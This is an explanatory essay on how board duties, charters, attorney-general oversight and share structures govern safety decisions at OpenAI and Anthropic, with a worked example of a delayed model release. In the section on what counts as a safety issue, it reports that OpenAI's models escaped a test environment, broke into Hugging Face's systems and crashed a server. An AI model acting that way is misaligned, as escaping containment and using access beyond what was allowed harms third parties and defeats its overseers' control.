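# Board oversight of safety in nonprofit-controlled and public-benefit AI companies, and reporting to state regulators

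## The legal forms and the officials who supervise them

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), have a public purpose in their charters, the founding documents that a corporation files with a state. At both companies, some or all of the directors are chosen by someone other than ordinary investors. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the company that builds and sells OpenAI's models. A trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Both arrangements are meant to produce a board that will put safety ahead of profit when the two conflict. Both companies are Delaware corporations with headquarters in San Francisco, so the law of Delaware and the officials of Delaware and California matter most to how these arrangements work.

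### Nonprofits, subsidiaries and public benefit corporations

A nonprofit corporation has no owners. It can earn money and hold large assets, but it must use them for the purpose in its charter and cannot distribute profits to the people who run it. It may control a for-profit subsidiary, which is a separate corporation with its own board, employees and often outside investors. Control usually comes from owning most of the shares, but the OpenAI Foundation holds less than a quarter of the equity in OpenAI Group PBC, the company behind ChatGPT, and controls it through a special class of stock. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between the state and the nonprofit, gives that stock the sole right to appoint directors.

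Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation whose charter names one or more specific public benefits. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the corporation's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. At least every two years, the corporation must give its stockholders a statement of the board's objectives for the public benefit and the corporation's success in meeting them. It does not have to publish that statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

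Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation, by contrast, may consider the interests of employees, customers or the public only so far as this benefits stockholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Delaware created the PBC in 2013. In 2020 it made the form easier to adopt by eliminating both the supermajority stockholder vote required to convert and the right of dissenting stockholders to have a court price their shares. The law firm Weil, in *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, counts nearly two dozen PBCs that are publicly traded or plan to be soon.

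The term "public benefit corporation" causes confusion because it has different meanings in California and Delaware. In California law, including the state's charity statute, it means a kind of nonprofit. A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) is a business that can pay dividends to investors. Delaware law does not allow a nonprofit corporation without stock to merge with a PBC.

Anthropic is a PBC, but it decided early on that the form was not enough. It explained why in a September 2023 post, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate their terms with a corporation. The general public has no contract with it, so it cannot charge for the harm it suffers or pay for the benefits it gets. Economists call such effects on third parties externalities. Anthropic argues that the larger the externalities, the worse the default rules of corporate governance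 serve the public, and that AI may produce larger ones than any earlier technology. PBC status allows directors to weigh the public's interests but does not make them answerable to the public, because only stockholders have the right to elect, remove or sue directors.

Under the statute, a director of a public benefit corporation does not owe a duty to someone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue to enforce directors' duty to balance that benefit against other interests, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

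### What a board does and what its members owe

The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter places the business and affairs of every corporation under the direction of its board, unless the charter provides otherwise. Stockholders own the company but do not run it, and most directors do not run it day to day either. The board selects and oversees the leadership team, especially the chief executive, and that team hires and manages everyone else. Managers therefore decide which model to train, how to test it and when to release it, unless the board has kept a decision for itself or one of its committees. Directors can overrule or replace managers, but they depend on them for most of what they know about the company.

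Directors are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to act in someone else's interest. Will (2026), a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, summarizes this duty as a promise "to be loyal, and to be careful".

The duty of care concerns how directors reach a decision. They must inform themselves and consider all the material information that is reasonably available, according to *The Corporate Guide*, an introduction for new directors by the law firm Faegre Drinker. A board would risk liability under this duty if it approved a risky release without asking for the test results, but probably not if it studied the results and then made a poor decision.

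The duty of loyalty concerns whose interest the directors serve. Taking the corporation's money is the most obvious breach, but Will describes the duty more broadly, as a state of mind in which the director's allegiance is undivided. Delaware courts generally let a decision stand if the directors were both loyal and careful. Lawyers call this the business judgment rule, and the State of Delaware, in *The Delaware Way*, presents it as a defining feature of its corporate law.

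The two duties are much the same in every kind of corporation. What differs is the person or purpose at the other end of them. Directors of an ordinary company owe them to the corporation and its stockholders. PBC directors do too, but they discharge them by balancing the three interests in the statute. A nonprofit has no stockholders, and under the California memorandum the OpenAI Foundation's directors owe their duties to the foundation, its mission and its public beneficiaries. OpenAI therefore has two boards with different duties, and some people sit on both. (On safety and security issues a provision in the company's charter narrows the gap, by having its directors consider only the mission.)

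Courts have said little about how a PBC board should strike its balance. The first Delaware decision on the subject, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, came on July 29, 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) describe the facts in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. A private PBC needed money and turned to two existing investors, one of whom had two designees on the board. An independent committee of directors negotiated convertible debt that would raise the investors' stake from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, mainly complaining that the committee had not properly tested the market for better terms.

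Under the Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 case, directors of an ordinary corporation must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders when they sell control of it. The court held that PBC directors must balance all three interests even when they sell control. It dismissed the claims because the PBC statute protects any informed and disinterested balancing decision unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it.

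That protection leaves directors with little to fear from stockholders, whether they delay a profitable model on safety grounds or release a dangerous one after an informed discussion. The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* were complaining about money, so the court had no reason to decide what would count as neglecting a public benefit. Anthropic credits Simmerman with helping to design its trust, so she is not an entirely detached commentator, but nothing in this account of the ruling seems to depend on her role there.

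### Why an attorney general supervises a charity

Stockholders who distrust a company's directors can vote them out, sue them or sell their shares. A charity has no stockholders. Its donors have given their money away, and its beneficiaries are often a broad class of people who may not know they are beneficiaries. Under American law, the state attorney general, who is the state's chief legal officer, holds a charity's directors to account on the beneficiaries' behalf.

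In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice described the attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries and gave OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The phrase comes from OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a system as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Attorney General Kathy Jennings, whom only Delaware voters elect, therefore has formal standing to act for people everywhere.

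In the memorandum's opening recitals, the California Attorney General cites the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act as the source of the office's primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, ensuring that charities comply with their articles of incorporation, and protecting charitable assets. The act also covers nonprofits from other states ("foreign" nonprofits) that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with headquarters and assets in California, so both states supervise it.

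Charity law mostly governs whether a charity uses its assets for the purposes in its charter. It is not specific to technology, but it covers AI safety at OpenAI because OpenAI's mission includes the safe development of AGI, so a reckless release would arguably depart from its charitable purpose.

The officials' accounts of what they sought from OpenAI in October 2025 reflect this mixture. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, listed the proper use of charitable assets, then safety, then OpenAI's staying in the state. Jennings had focused on putting the safety mission ahead of the company's financial interests, on the nonprofit's control, and on fair treatment of the nonprofit in the deal. Her office named independent counsel and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, as its outside advisers, but no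 AI specialists. That is understandable in a review of a corporate transaction but would be a weakness in a review of a model.

No nonprofit controls Anthropic, so the two states' supervision of charities does not obviously extend to the company itself. No public official represents the people Anthropic is meant to benefit in the way that Jennings represents OpenAI's beneficiaries.

### The two companies from founding to 2026

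OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm, controlled by the nonprofit and with a cap on investors' returns, to raise more capital than donations would supply. Its partnership with Microsoft began the same year. OpenAI later proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business, but dropped that part of the plan after the two attorneys general intervened. In October 2025 it turned the for-profit arm into OpenAI Group PBC, with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still in control. The California memorandum is dated October 27, and Delaware announced its statement of no objection the next day. Fortune reported that the deal left Microsoft with a stake of about 27%, worth around $135 billion, and lifted a restriction on OpenAI's ability to raise capital.

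Anthropic's seven co-founders started the company in 2021. Its stated purpose as a PBC is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The documents for its first major funding round that year included an early version of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, then called the Long-Term Benefit Committee. The company spent about two years revising the design and recruiting trustees, and by September 2023 it had amended its charter to create a class of stock for the trust alone. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an article by the trust's designers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the number of directors the trust could choose was to grow in steps from one of five to three.

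On October 26, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed to go public on Nasdaq. On the cover pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for the offering, Anthropic warns investors of a "novel capital and corporate governance structure". Trading began on November 19. The company raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the shares opened 34% above the offer price, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). The new public stockholders cannot outvote either the co-founders or the trust, as The Tech Portal notes in *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

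| | OpenAI Group PBC | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who owns it | Microsoft (about 27% in October 2025), the OpenAI Foundation, employees and other investors | Co-founders, employees, companies such as Amazon and Google, and since November 2026 the public |
| Who appoints the directors | The OpenAI Foundation's board appoints all of them | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; other stockholders elect the rest, with 50.1% of that vote in the co-founders' hands |
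| Who supervises it for the public | The attorneys general of Delaware and California, through their authority over the foundation | No charity regulator; the trustees, through their power over directors |

The trust may not fully control its four board seats. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a news aggregator item and so a weak source, reports that the trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to elect or remove one of the four directors, and that the founders are likely to control that committee. On the cover of its S-1, Anthropic writes that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors.

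Most decisions at either company will never test these arrangements. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that public benefit and commercial success seldom conflict from day to day, and that it built the trust with extreme events in mind. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit is costly. The hard case arises when management wants to release a model or keep training it and the directors think that is unsafe. The question for both companies is whether their boards can change such a decision.

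Legal power does not ensure that a board's decision will last. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees and investors pressed for his return, Microsoft's chief executive mediated, and OpenAI reinstated him on November 22.

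## Writing the duty that directors owe on safety

The OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 served a charitable mission. OpenAI had told investors that the duty to this mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, in a notice in the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the operating agreement of one company in its old structure. The notice did not limit that priority to safety.

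OpenAI came to regard this as an obstacle to raising money. In a December 2024 post, *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, it complained that the structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. By May 2025 it was planning a PBC that "has to consider the interests of both shareholders and the mission" (OpenAI, 2025). Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring, objected that the new company's directors would not have to put the mission first unless its certificate of incorporation (its corporate charter) changed the default. The attorneys general settled on a compromise in which directors consider only the mission on safety and security, but balance it with other interests on everything else, as the directors of any other PBC do.

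### Three duties

Directors ordinarily owe their duty to stockholders. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, quote the Delaware standard that directors must seek to "maximize the value of the corporation over the long-term" for stockholders. Directors may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. The offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that, in his view, the directors would have breached their duty by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police the public square.

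The second duty, which applies to PBCs, is to balance the interests of stockholders, the people the company affects, and the public benefit in its charter. Sections 362 and 365(a) of the Delaware Code impose this duty without ranking or weighting the three interests. The definition of "public benefit" includes reducing negative effects, so preventing an AI system from doing harm can count as a public benefit in itself.

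OpenAI's mission-only rule is the third. It removes stockholders' financial interests from the scale for one class of decisions.

### How far the statute protects a director who balances badly

A PBC director who weighs the three interests and gets the answer wrong has two protections. The first, in section 365(b), covers informed, disinterested and minimally sensible decisions, and the court applied it in *Drakes Landing*. Owning the company's stock, even a large amount of it, does not by itself make a director "interested". Greco and Guarnera conclude that section 365(b) works as a statutory business judgment rule.

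That case was easy to decide because, as Greco and Guarnera report, the plaintiffs conceded that the committee members were independent and did not challenge how the committee had balanced the other two interests. The court also left open whether a stricter test, which it called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, might apply when a PBC sells control. Under that test, a judge would ask whether the balance fell within a range of reasonableness.

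The second layer matters when a director fails the first, for example by approving a release without reading the test results. Under section 365(c), if the director has no conflict of interest, a failure to balance is not bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of sections 102(b)(7) and 145 of Delaware's corporation law. Section 102(b)(7) lets a charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Section 145 lets a company cover the legal costs of directors who acted in good faith. At a company whose charter has the usual clause excusing damages, an honest but careless director would probably pay nothing. A court could still block the decision if a stockholder with a large enough holding sued.

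Section 365(c) allows an exception where "the certificate of incorporation so provides", so a company that wanted a stricter duty could write into its charter that failing to meet the balancing requirement is a breach of the duty of loyalty.

In practice the PBC duty mostly regulates how a board reaches its decision. Greco and Guarnera sensibly advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests, but a PBC board has to prove little else.

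### What the California agreement adds

Paragraphs 3 to 8 of the California Attorney General's agreement with OpenAI deal with duty, for both the nonprofit and the company.

Paragraph 3 gives the company the same mission as the nonprofit, and keeps the nonprofit's mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation at the time of the restructuring. Paragraph 4 requires the company to publish the "OpenAI Charter", a statement of principles unrelated to the corporate charter. It includes a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomes the paragraph but points out that the promise would bind the company legally only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

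Under paragraphs 5 and 6, the nonprofit's directors must act in support of the mission, with loyalty and care, and must see that the nonprofit carries out its charitable purpose. Paragraph 7 requires the nonprofit's written approval for certain changes by the company, including any amendment to Article III of the company's certificate. That article states the mission and, according to Not For Private Gain, also contains the mission-only rule. The company's board therefore cannot repeal the rule alone, although most of the nonprofit directors who would have to approve the repeal also sit on the company's board.

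Under paragraph 8, the company's certificate must require its board to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". Directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". That last phrase also excludes the interests of employees, business customers and suppliers, except so far as these people are part of the humanity that the mission is meant to benefit.

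The agreement describes the rule as consistent with section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which puts the board in charge unless the charter provides otherwise. The reasoning seems to be that if a charter can take a decision away from the board, it can also leave the decision with the board and limit the grounds on which the board makes it.

A stockholder could argue that the mission-only rule conflicts with the statute. Section 365(a) requires PBC directors to balance three interests and makes no exception for charters, and under section 361 the PBC provisions prevail where they differ from the rest of the corporation law. OpenAI could reply that the mission is one of the three interests, and that its stockholders bought shares under a charter that gives the mission full weight on safety. The second reply seems reasonable, and two attorneys general accepted the rule, but *Drakes Landing*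 did not concern a clause of this kind, so the question looks open.

Section 365(b) protects directors when they make decisions that involve the balancing requirement. If the mission-only rule replaces balancing on safety issues, OpenAI's directors may have to rely on the general business judgment rule for safety decisions instead.

### A delayed release under each duty

An example with invented figures shows the difference. A company has finished a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Management wants to release it now, and the safety staff want two more months of testing. The delay would cost the company $500 million in profit each month, or $1 billion in total. Users would lose $200 million in benefits over the two months.

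Without the extra testing, criminals might use the model in an attack that does $100 billion of damage to other people and costs the company a further $5 billion in lawsuits and lost business. The safety staff put the chance of this at 3%, and the product team puts it at 0.3%. For simplicity, we assume that two months of testing would remove the risk entirely.

| | Ordinary duty | PBC balancing duty | Mission-only rule |
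| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directors must weigh | Long-term value to stockholders | All three statutory interests | The mission |
| They may weigh | Harm to others, as far as it affects that value | Any reasonable weighting of the three | Anything that bears on the mission, including users' benefits |
| They may not | Sacrifice stockholder value for the public's sake | Leave one of the interests out | Weigh stockholders' returns or any other separate interest |
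| Cost of waiting that counts | $1 billion | $1.2 billion | $200 million |
| Expected loss avoided, at 3% | $150 million | $3.15 billion | $3 billion |
| Expected loss avoided, at 0.3% | $15 million | $315 million | $300 million |
| The arithmetic favors | Release on either estimate | Delay at 3%, release at 0.3% | Delay on either estimate |

Under the ordinary duty, the $100 billion of damage to other people matters only to the extent of the $5 billion loss that the company itself would bear. The directors could still choose to wait, and a court would very likely defer to them if they judged that an attack would bring years of hostile regulation. But they could not wait if they conceded that doing so would make stockholders poorer.

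In the PBC column, every dollar lost counts equally, no matter who loses it. The statute does not require this equal weighting, and a board could give more weight to either side's losses and keep its protection. The balancing duty therefore permits delay but does not strictly require it.

Under the mission-only rule, directors leave out the company's $1 billion but still count the users' $200 million. The rule does not require them to hold back every risky model. If two months of early access were worth $1 billion to users, the decision would again depend on which estimate the directors believed.

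Real boards don't get probabilities this clear, and under the mission-only rule directors still have to decide whom to believe when their experts disagree. A director who wants the revenue can side with the product team's 0.3%, estimate the benefits to users generously, and never mention money. I think the rule is more likely to fail this way than through open defiance.

### What counts as a safety and security issue

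The rule applies only once someone has classified a decision as a safety or security matter, and Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that OpenAI has never publicly described how it interprets those words. Before the restructuring, a contributor to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* urged OpenAI to define "safe" AGI and benefit to all of humanity in the new company's charter, but Paragraph 8 defines neither.

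Paragraph 8 of the agreement expressly covers everything members of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) do in that role, and paragraph 9 describes the committee's work as overseeing safety and security practices in "model development and deployment". The rule surely covers a decision to release a model. It also appears to cover training methods, containment during tests and the monitoring of models inside the company, since these are part of development.

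Other decisions are harder to classify, such as cutting the budget for safety research, signing a military contract, or lobbying against a safety law. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule in 2025 for not explicitly covering lobbying, where commercial interests can also conflict with the mission. If the rule is read narrowly, all of these are business decisions in which directors may consider stockholders' returns, even though they affect how safe later models will be.

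The rule also binds directors, but employees make most safety decisions. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models crashed an internal server on July 4, and within three days OpenAI had patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations. Not For Private Gain rates the company "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of this and other incidents. The incident is good evidence of poor safety practice but weaker evidence of a breach of paragraph 8, because nothing public shows that directors took part in these decisions or what they considered.

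A better clause would list the decisions it covers, such as starting a large training run, using a model internally or releasing it. It would also name who decides whether the clause covers a doubtful case. If management decides, it can avoid the mission-only rule by calling a question commercial.

### Revenue as a means to the mission

Paragraph 8 forbids directors from considering stockholders' financial interests, but it does not clearly forbid them from considering money. In the example, a director could count the $1 billion as a benefit to humanity by arguing that it would pay for safety research and computing power, and that a company that falls behind cannot influence how AGI turns out.

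OpenAI's *Our structure* encourages this reasoning by saying that the PBC form ensures that "mission and commercial success advance together". If they always did, the mission-only rule would make no difference.

The argument that revenue serves the mission is sometimes legitimate. A company that ran out of money could not carry out its safety work, and a director who ignored that would serve the mission badly. But every dollar of revenue helps the mission in some way, so if directors accept the argument in general terms, it would justify any decision that raises revenue. A director who relies on it should be able to say what the extra money would buy and why a two-month delay would prevent the company from buying it. The OpenAI Charter also counts against the argument, because a mission that may one day require OpenAI to stop competing and assist a rival cannot be the same as OpenAI's commercial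 success.

### The word "safely" and the text that binds

American charities describe their mission each year on Form 990, a public filing with the IRS. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to OpenAI's description over nine filings. The latest change drew attention because it removed the word "safely".

Simon Willison, a software developer, compared OpenAI's mission statements year by year and found that "safely" appeared only in the 2022 and 2023 filings. In the 2021 filing, OpenAI described developing and responsibly deploying "safe AI technology". In the 2022 filing, the mission became to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and OpenAI kept this wording in the 2023 filing. In the filing for 2024, which became public in November 2025, OpenAI cut the statement to one sentence, which says the mission is to ensure that artificial general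 intelligence benefits all of humanity.

That sentence matches the purpose in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes and which is contrasted there with "the private gain of any person". Paragraph 3 of the California agreement preserves the certificate's wording, and OpenAI (2026) used the same sentence in its policy agenda that June. The tax form had differed from these documents, but changing it did not alter any director's duty, because the duty comes from the certificate.

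A scholar of nonprofit accountability nevertheless argues in The Conversation that the change signals a higher priority for profit, and that it will be hard to hold boards to safety when neither mission statement mentions it. The second point is partly persuasive. A release that led to a catastrophe would fail to benefit humanity on any reading, but a director can more easily defend a smaller or disputed risk when the mission statement omits safety. However, the Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI, so at least one of the supervising states treats safety as part of the mission.

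The deletion of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" may matter more as a signal. Those words were a rebuttal to the argument that revenue serves the mission, and the remaining sentence has no equivalent.

### Anthropic's purpose and its warnings to investors

Anthropic's stated purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". Its directors can cite the word "responsible" to justify caution, while OpenAI's one-sentence mission has no comparable wording. Anthropic's purpose also implies that the company will develop AI itself, whereas OpenAI could in principle fulfil its mission by helping someone else.

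Anthropic's directors have the ordinary PBC duty toward the company's purpose, and the cover of its share prospectus contains no exception for safety. The purpose is durable, at least formally. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the public benefit provisions would still bind directors even if the stock that elects a majority of them passed to someone with no commitment to the mission.

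The prospectus is much more guarded about results. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of "Company Purpose" in its 318 pages, where Anthropic also warns that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". The company adds that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, and that its efforts to reduce them may not succeed. Companies write such warnings largely to protect themselves from suits by disappointed investors. The warnings don't change the directors' duty, and they are poor evidence of how the board would decide a hard case. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

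When deciding on safety, Anthropic's directors may weigh stockholders' returns for their own sake, but OpenAI's may not. In the example, an Anthropic director could openly count the $1 billion and vote to release based on the product team's estimate, or could vote to delay. The statute would protect either vote if it was informed and disinterested. An OpenAI director who voted to release would have to justify the vote without counting the stockholders' $1 billion, or show how that money served humanity.

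## Deciding who appoints and removes the directors

A charter can specify what directors should weigh, but Delaware law gives them wide discretion in how they weigh it. The choice of directors may therefore affect a decision such as delaying the release more than the wording of their duty does.

### OpenAI's Class N stock

A corporation can divide the rights that usually come with a share, giving one class of stock most of the financial rights and another the votes. At OpenAI Group PBC, the right to choose directors belongs to Class N common stock, which the Foundation holds. The company's certificate of incorporation authorizes about 17.9 billion shares of common stock and 5.5 billion of preferred stock, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The Foundation's power over the board does not depend on how many of these shares it owns.

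The agreement with the California Attorney General protects this right. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N stock, to create most other kinds of stock that vote on directors, or to amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N holder in particular. Large investors in start-ups often bargain with management for a board seat, but at OpenAI they would need the Foundation's consent. The Foundation could give up its Class N stock, and paragraph 2 of the agreement leaves that decision to the Foundation's board.

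Nobody outside the Foundation elects its board. The nonprofit's founding certificate, part of a California charity registration by OpenAI (2017), made it a non-stock corporation, so it has no stockholders to elect directors, and the board fills its own vacancies. The two attorneys general supervise the directors but don't vote on who serves.

### Who else can remove an OpenAI director

Under the California agreement, the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors, but only "the power and authority" to remove them. Delaware News (2025) lists Delaware's conditions in nearly the same terms, and Not For Private Gain (2026) also uses the phrase "sole power to appoint and power to remove". Lawyers negotiated this text, so the missing "sole" is probably deliberate. The omission could allow someone else to remove a director whom the Foundation wants to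 keep.

The company's certificate of incorporation governs the removal of directors, and the California agreement quotes only parts of it. If the certificate had no special clause on removal, section 141(k) of Delaware's corporation law would let a majority of the shares that can vote for directors remove them, with or without cause. When the certificate gives one class the right to elect a director, only that class can vote to remove the director without cause. Class N elects all of OpenAI's directors, so by default the Foundation alone could remove them without cause. A wider right for investors would have to come from the certificate. The Court of Chancery can also remove a director in narrow cases of crime or proven disloyalty.

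One of the quoted clauses suggests such a right. The Foundation must approve any new stock "entitled to vote on the election of directors", but the company may issue Class B common stock for an acquisition without that approval. This exception would be unnecessary if Class B stock could never vote on directors. Only the Foundation can appoint directors while it holds Class N, so the Class B vote may concern removal, or it may take effect only if the Foundation gives up Class N. Neither state agreement settles this or specifies how large a vote other stockholders would need to remove a director.

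The size of the vote required to remove a director would matter a great deal. Suppose the certificate let holders of two-thirds of the non-Foundation stock remove one. In October 2025, by OpenAI's account, the Foundation held about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%, which left about 47% with employees and other investors. Two-thirds of the non-Foundation stock would be just over 49% of the company. Removal would therefore require Microsoft's support, and Microsoft would need the holders of a little under half of the other non-Foundation stock to vote with it.

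Even then, the investors could not choose the replacement. If they removed a director who had voted to halt a release, the Foundation could appoint someone equally cautious. But the threat of removal might still influence a director who wanted to stay. A state could rule this out by requiring the "sole power to appoint and remove" and attaching the removal clause to the agreement.

### Dismissing OpenAI's chief executive

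The power to remove directors is separate from the power to dismiss the chief executive, which OpenAI seems to have made harder to use. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that bylaws from October 2025 require a two-thirds vote of the for-profit company's nonemployee directors to dismiss the chief executive. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. This account deserves some caution because it comes from an e-commerce newsletter relaying the analysis of David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as Elon Musk's expert in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

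On a board with seven nonemployee directors, the rule would require five votes to dismiss the chief executive, so three directors could block the dismissal. The Foundation could replace those three if a majority of its own board agreed. However, most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so some of the directors who had blocked the dismissal would take part in deciding on their own replacement.

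### Anthropic's trust and its trustees

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share of Anthropic's Class T stock, which has no economic rights and no expiration date. Citing the October prospectus, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a 1-for-1,000 reverse split on September 17 reduced the trust's holding to one share. The trustees use this share to elect directors, who are called Class T directors.

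The trust has five trustee seats. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search, and the trustees elect their own successors for one-year terms. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new trustees and consider their views, according to the trust's designers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Management therefore has a say in who joins but, by this account, no veto. Trustees answer mainly to each other, since a trustee who loses the confidence of colleagues can be out within a year.

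The trust's membership has changed quickly. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND, left in December 2023, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, left in April 2024 for a government post. When Anthropic announced the appointment of former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke in July 2026, the only remaining founding trustee was the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who became a trustee in January 2026, later stepped down to become a senior executive at Anthropic, which is relevant to the trust's independence.

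Lichtenberg reports that the trust had four trustees and one vacancy by the time of the October prospectus. The other two were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* dates the news of Stubbs' arrival to October 21, less than a month before the shares began trading. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise, but none of the four made a career in technical AI safety. If the trustees decide by majority, a two-to-two split over removing a director would leave that director in place.

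### Class F and two votes at Anthropic

A single Class F share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the vote on general matters and on the other three board seats. Anthropic planned to issue it before the listing to the Founder LLC, which the seven co-founders own. The share carries no right to dividends or other money. The Class A shares, including those the public buys, together carry the remaining 49.9% of the vote.

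Suppose a Class T director votes for a release that the trustees consider reckless, and the trustees replace the director by voting their one share. Every public investor and all seven founders may object, but none of them can vote on that seat. The new director owes duties to Anthropic and its purpose, and the trustees cannot tell that director how to vote on the next release.

This assumes the trust fully controls its four seats, but the nominating committee reportedly has a right of consent over one of them. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. If the committee does have that right, the trust fully controls only three of the seven seats, one short of a majority. It could still block an unwanted replacement by refusing to vote for one, but it could not be sure of getting four directors who shared its view.

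Votes on the other three seats work differently. In April 2026 those seats were held by chief executive Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, and Yasmin Razavi, who joined the board around the time of a 2023 funding round. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to cast the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and a majority directs all of it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. If four founders wanted to keep a director and three did not, the director would win by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every Class A share went the other way. The trust would have no vote, and the three dissenting founders could use only their Class A shares, of which the seven founders together hold about 1.7 billion.

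Lichtenberg reports that if the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F vote is split in the same proportion as the public's Class A votes. If one founder had left and the others divided three against three, a candidate with 60% of the Class A votes would also get 60% of the Class F vote, so the public would in effect decide. The Class F share disappears once the Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

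Even then, public stockholders would not gain full control. KSL reports that the board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms. Under Delaware law, stockholders can remove directors on such a staggered board only for cause, unless the certificate provides otherwise. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing CNBC, reports that the prospectus warns investors that the present structure could make it harder for stockholders to vote directors out.

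The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to elect Class T directors willing to do so. Four directors could outvote the other three and dismiss Dario Amodei, but the trust could not remove him from the board, because the founders' share carries the right to fill his seat. With the support of four of the founders, he could remain a director after losing his job.

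### How many directors the trust had elected

The trust had formal power to elect directors well before it had appointed a majority of the board. In 2023 it could elect one of five directors, and in May 2024 it made its first appointment, Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the data-software company Confluent. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* credits the trust with the choice. A year later the trust appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025).

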